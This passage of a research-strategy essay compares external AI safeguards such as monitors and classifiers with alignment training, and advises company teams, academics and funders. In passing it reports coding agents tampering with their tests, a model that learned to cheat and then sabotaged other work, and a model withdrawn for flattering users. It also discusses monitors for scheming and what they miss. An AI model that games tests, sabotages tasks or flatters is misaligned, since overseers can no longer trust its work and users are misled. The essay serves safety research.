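The other reply, from Anthropic's essay, is that the checks need to last only until human-level AI can do much of the safety research. This is the best answer to the objection, but it is also a reason not to move everyone to external safeguards. If nobody has been working on how to align superhuman systems, the AI systems doing that research will have less to build on, and people will find it harder to judge their results.

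### Protection may encourage risk

A safeguard can increase total risk if it leads a company to use a dangerous model more. Suppose it halves the chance of a disaster in each month of use. If the company then uses the model for three months instead of one, the total risk rises by about half. Delaney and colleagues think control research would make AI more useful to a company only through wider deployment, perhaps including deployment of misaligned models.

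But successful training has the same effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique, and it also made language models much more useful. A company may take more risk with a model that appears well behaved than with one that everyone knows needs guarding.

External safeguards pose one extra danger because the company can remove them later, when customers may rely on the product and every false alarm costs money. Hobbhahn wants a company's leaders to agree in advance on the evidence that would make them pause development, and they could make a similar agreement about removing a safeguard. Researchers can help by stating what their safeguard can't detect, so that the company has less excuse to treat it as permission to do anything.

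Uneven adoption could also make matters worse. Some supporters of policy work argue that, without regulation, only careful companies would adopt new safeguards, which would slow them down. Careless companies would then pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, so the most dangerous systems would come from the companies least interested in safety.

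The argument's weakest point is its assumption that safeguards noticeably slow a company down. Anthropic's newest classifiers are too inexpensive to determine who leads the industry, though OpenAI's more expensive monitoring, or a pause of several weeks, might. Training methods also vary in cost, so the argument supports using inexpensive techniques, whether external safeguards or training methods, and adopting rules that bind every developer where no inexpensive technique exists.

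### Techniques that developers want

Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, proposes a way around uneven adoption that applies to techniques both inside and outside model training. As more developers in more countries approach the frontier, he argues, "we're only as safe as the least safe model", because people who want to cause harm will choose the most vulnerable one. Without widespread international regulation, he says, researchers should aim for techniques so good that every developer wants them. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which no law requires but which a developer would be at a disadvantage without.

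Some external safeguards could meet this standard. A business would probably pay extra for a monitor that stops a coding agent from deleting company files. Training models to be honest is also a good candidate. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to find honesty extremely valuable even if they cared only about usefulness, and Gleave thinks many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie about having finished a task.

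But customers can't easily tell which model that is. Gleave suggests that researchers help consumers and governments compare models' safety. His organisation, FAR.AI, later made a leaderboard that does this for jailbreaks.

The standard excludes some important work. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons improves the product for almost nobody, and a monitor for scheming may run for years without finding anything. Developers need another reason to adopt these, such as a release policy or a law. Popular techniques can also be bad for safety. A model that learns from what people like may learn to flatter them, and Gleave describes flattery as one of the most glaring failures of alignment. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of a model because it was too eager to agree with users. Researchers who follow Gleave's advice still need to measure how a technique affects safety, separately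 from how much developers want it.

### What training research could borrow

Researchers who work on training could copy some of the features that make external safeguards easy for a company to try.

Measuring a method's drawbacks is the easiest practice for alignment researchers to copy from work on external safeguards. A paper may report that a method reduces deception in a test, but a developer also needs to know how much extra computing power the training needs, whether the model becomes worse at ordinary tasks and how many more harmless requests it refuses. Measurements on models of several sizes would give some idea of how these effects change with scale.

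A reversible trial is harder to arrange, but a researcher can design the method as a separate step near the end of fine-tuning. The developer can then save a copy of the model from just before that step, give each version to a small share of users, and return to the earlier one if the new one does worse. The bumpers strategy already requires saved copies like these. A change to pretraining is harder to undo, so researchers have to rely more on trials with small models.

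It also helps to have a particular user in mind. Anthropic's classifiers had one, because the company needed better protection before it released a model, but it isn't obvious which team at an AI company wants to use debate. A training method that stops coding agents from tampering with their tests would have a clearer user, since any company that sells a coding agent has a team that would want it. Test tampering is also a real case of misalignment. According to Gleave, companies have put significant effort into the problem because it makes the agents less useful, and his own engineers still encounter it often.

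Not all research should have to find a user this early. If it did, nobody would work on new kinds of AI that are safer by design. For fields such as interpretability and debate, Hobbhahn suggests that some people continue the basic research while others apply today's methods to a realistic problem. The second group could, for instance, use the best available interpretability tool to build a monitor for a frontier model and test how well it works.

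Training researchers can't copy everything from work on external safeguards. Fixing one trained behaviour may change others, so external safeguards will remain the better tool for problems that need a new fix every few weeks.

### What a laboratory team can add

A safety team inside an AI company has access to unreleased models, training records and real traffic, and can talk to the people who would install its work. Since the company already has commercial reasons to maintain its filters, the team can add more by working on protections that customers never see.

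Hobbhahn recommends that every AI company have a full team working on monitors, and that it prioritize monitoring agents that work inside the company over ordinary chatbots. When he wrote this, he thought nobody had tried very hard to make such monitors work. OpenAI has since tried hard, so the more neglected task there may be finding out what the monitors miss.

The team should also have input into training, because a new model can make an old monitor less reliable. It is best placed to compare the two kinds of protection, since it can address the same fault with a monitor and with a change in training, then measure the benefits and drawbacks of each. Outsiders would learn a great deal from the results, and Anthropic's essay recommends that companies share what they learn when they find and correct misalignment.

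### What an academic group can add

Universities have much less computing power than AI companies and usually can't see how people use commercial models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. An academic group that builds its own general-purpose filter will probably produce a worse version of something companies already have.

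Anyone can run openly released models without external safeguards, so Gleave wants more research on safeguards that survive tampering and on removing dangerous material before pretraining. This is training research, and universities can do some of it on small models. Delaney and colleagues also consider mechanistic interpretability well suited to universities, because progress doesn't require the largest models and the results are easy to publish.

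Academics can also test the companies' safeguards, but they should do more than find flaws. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that researchers may have too little incentive to build defences rather than find attacks. Its evidence comes from papers cited in 37 overviews of AI security, so the argument may not apply to alignment. Still, a group that finds a weakness could usually contribute more by proposing a fix or working out how often a monitor misses similar cases. To do this well, the group would need some of the access to deployment data that Strauss and colleagues recommend.

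*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that universities should, in principle, take on questions too speculative or long-term to appeal to shareholders. This is good advice for a group that expects AI to develop slowly, or that has an idea AI researchers could later continue. A group that expects powerful AI within two years and has a company willing to test its work has good reason to work on an external safeguard.

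### What a funder can add

A funder can support both kinds of research without choosing one forecast. Its main task is to find good work that nobody else will pay for. Delaney and colleagues suggest funding different research from what the companies fund. They name model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as areas likely to progress slowly without outside money.

Their list dates from 2024, so a funder should check it before relying on it. Gleave describes later research in which Anthropic staff trained a model in realistic programming environments, where it learned to cheat and then began to sabotage work in other ways. That is close to model organisms research, which the companies had little incentive to do. A British government agency had already put £59 million into AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, a topic the companies had largely ignored, so that gap may also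 have been filled.

Outside money for external safeguards is probably best spent on independent testing. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may prefer tests its models can pass. Hiring an outside firm doesn't fully solve this, because the firm may worry about losing the next contract if its test is strict. A tester funded by a foundation or a government can report that a monitor doesn't work without that worry.
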